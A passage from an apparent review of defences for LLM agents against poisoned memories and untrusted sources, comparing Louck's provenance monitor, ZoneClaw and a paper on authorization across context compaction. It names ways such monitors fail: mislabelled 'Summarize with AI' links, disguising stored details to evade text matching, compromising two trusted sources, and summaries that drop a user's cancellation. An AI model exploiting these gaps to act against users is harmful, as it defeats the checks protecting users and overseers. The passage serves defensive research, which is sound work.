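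A computer check of a small formal model, with three memory entries and up to two sessions, found no violation in any of its 3,270 reachable states. Louck extends the argument to larger systems, partly by hand. The guarantee holds only if the monitor labels every channel correctly, a condition assumed in the main experiments. For example, the monitor would probably label the prompt in a "Summarize with AI" link as the user's. Attackers can also succeed by controlling enough trusted sources, and 67% of attacks worked when two independent sources were compromised.

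The monitor also has to know which stored detail the agent used. In one set of tests, Louck identified it by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the detail. It is also unclear how often two independent sources would be available in everyday work. Whenever they weren't, users would have to approve the action.

ZoneClaw needs no authenticated channels, and it covers some harm that Louck leaves out. Its monitor controls consequential actions but lets untrusted memories influence answers if the agent shows where those memories came from, so it would not block the bad advice in the false documentation attack or the recommendation of a false supplier. But for payments and messages, its fixed rule is probably safer than having a model judge each claim, if the labels are correct.

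Correct labels can still mislead an agent about what the user wants. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) notes that checking origin alone does not reveal whether a user's message is missing, repeated or out of order. If the office manager approves an order and then cancels it, a summary that omits the cancellation may still contain only genuine messages from the manager. The paper proposes checking the complete sequence of the user's messages within a session before the agent acts. ZoneClaw's failed status update had a similar cause, but the missing message was a permission and the only harm was a delay.
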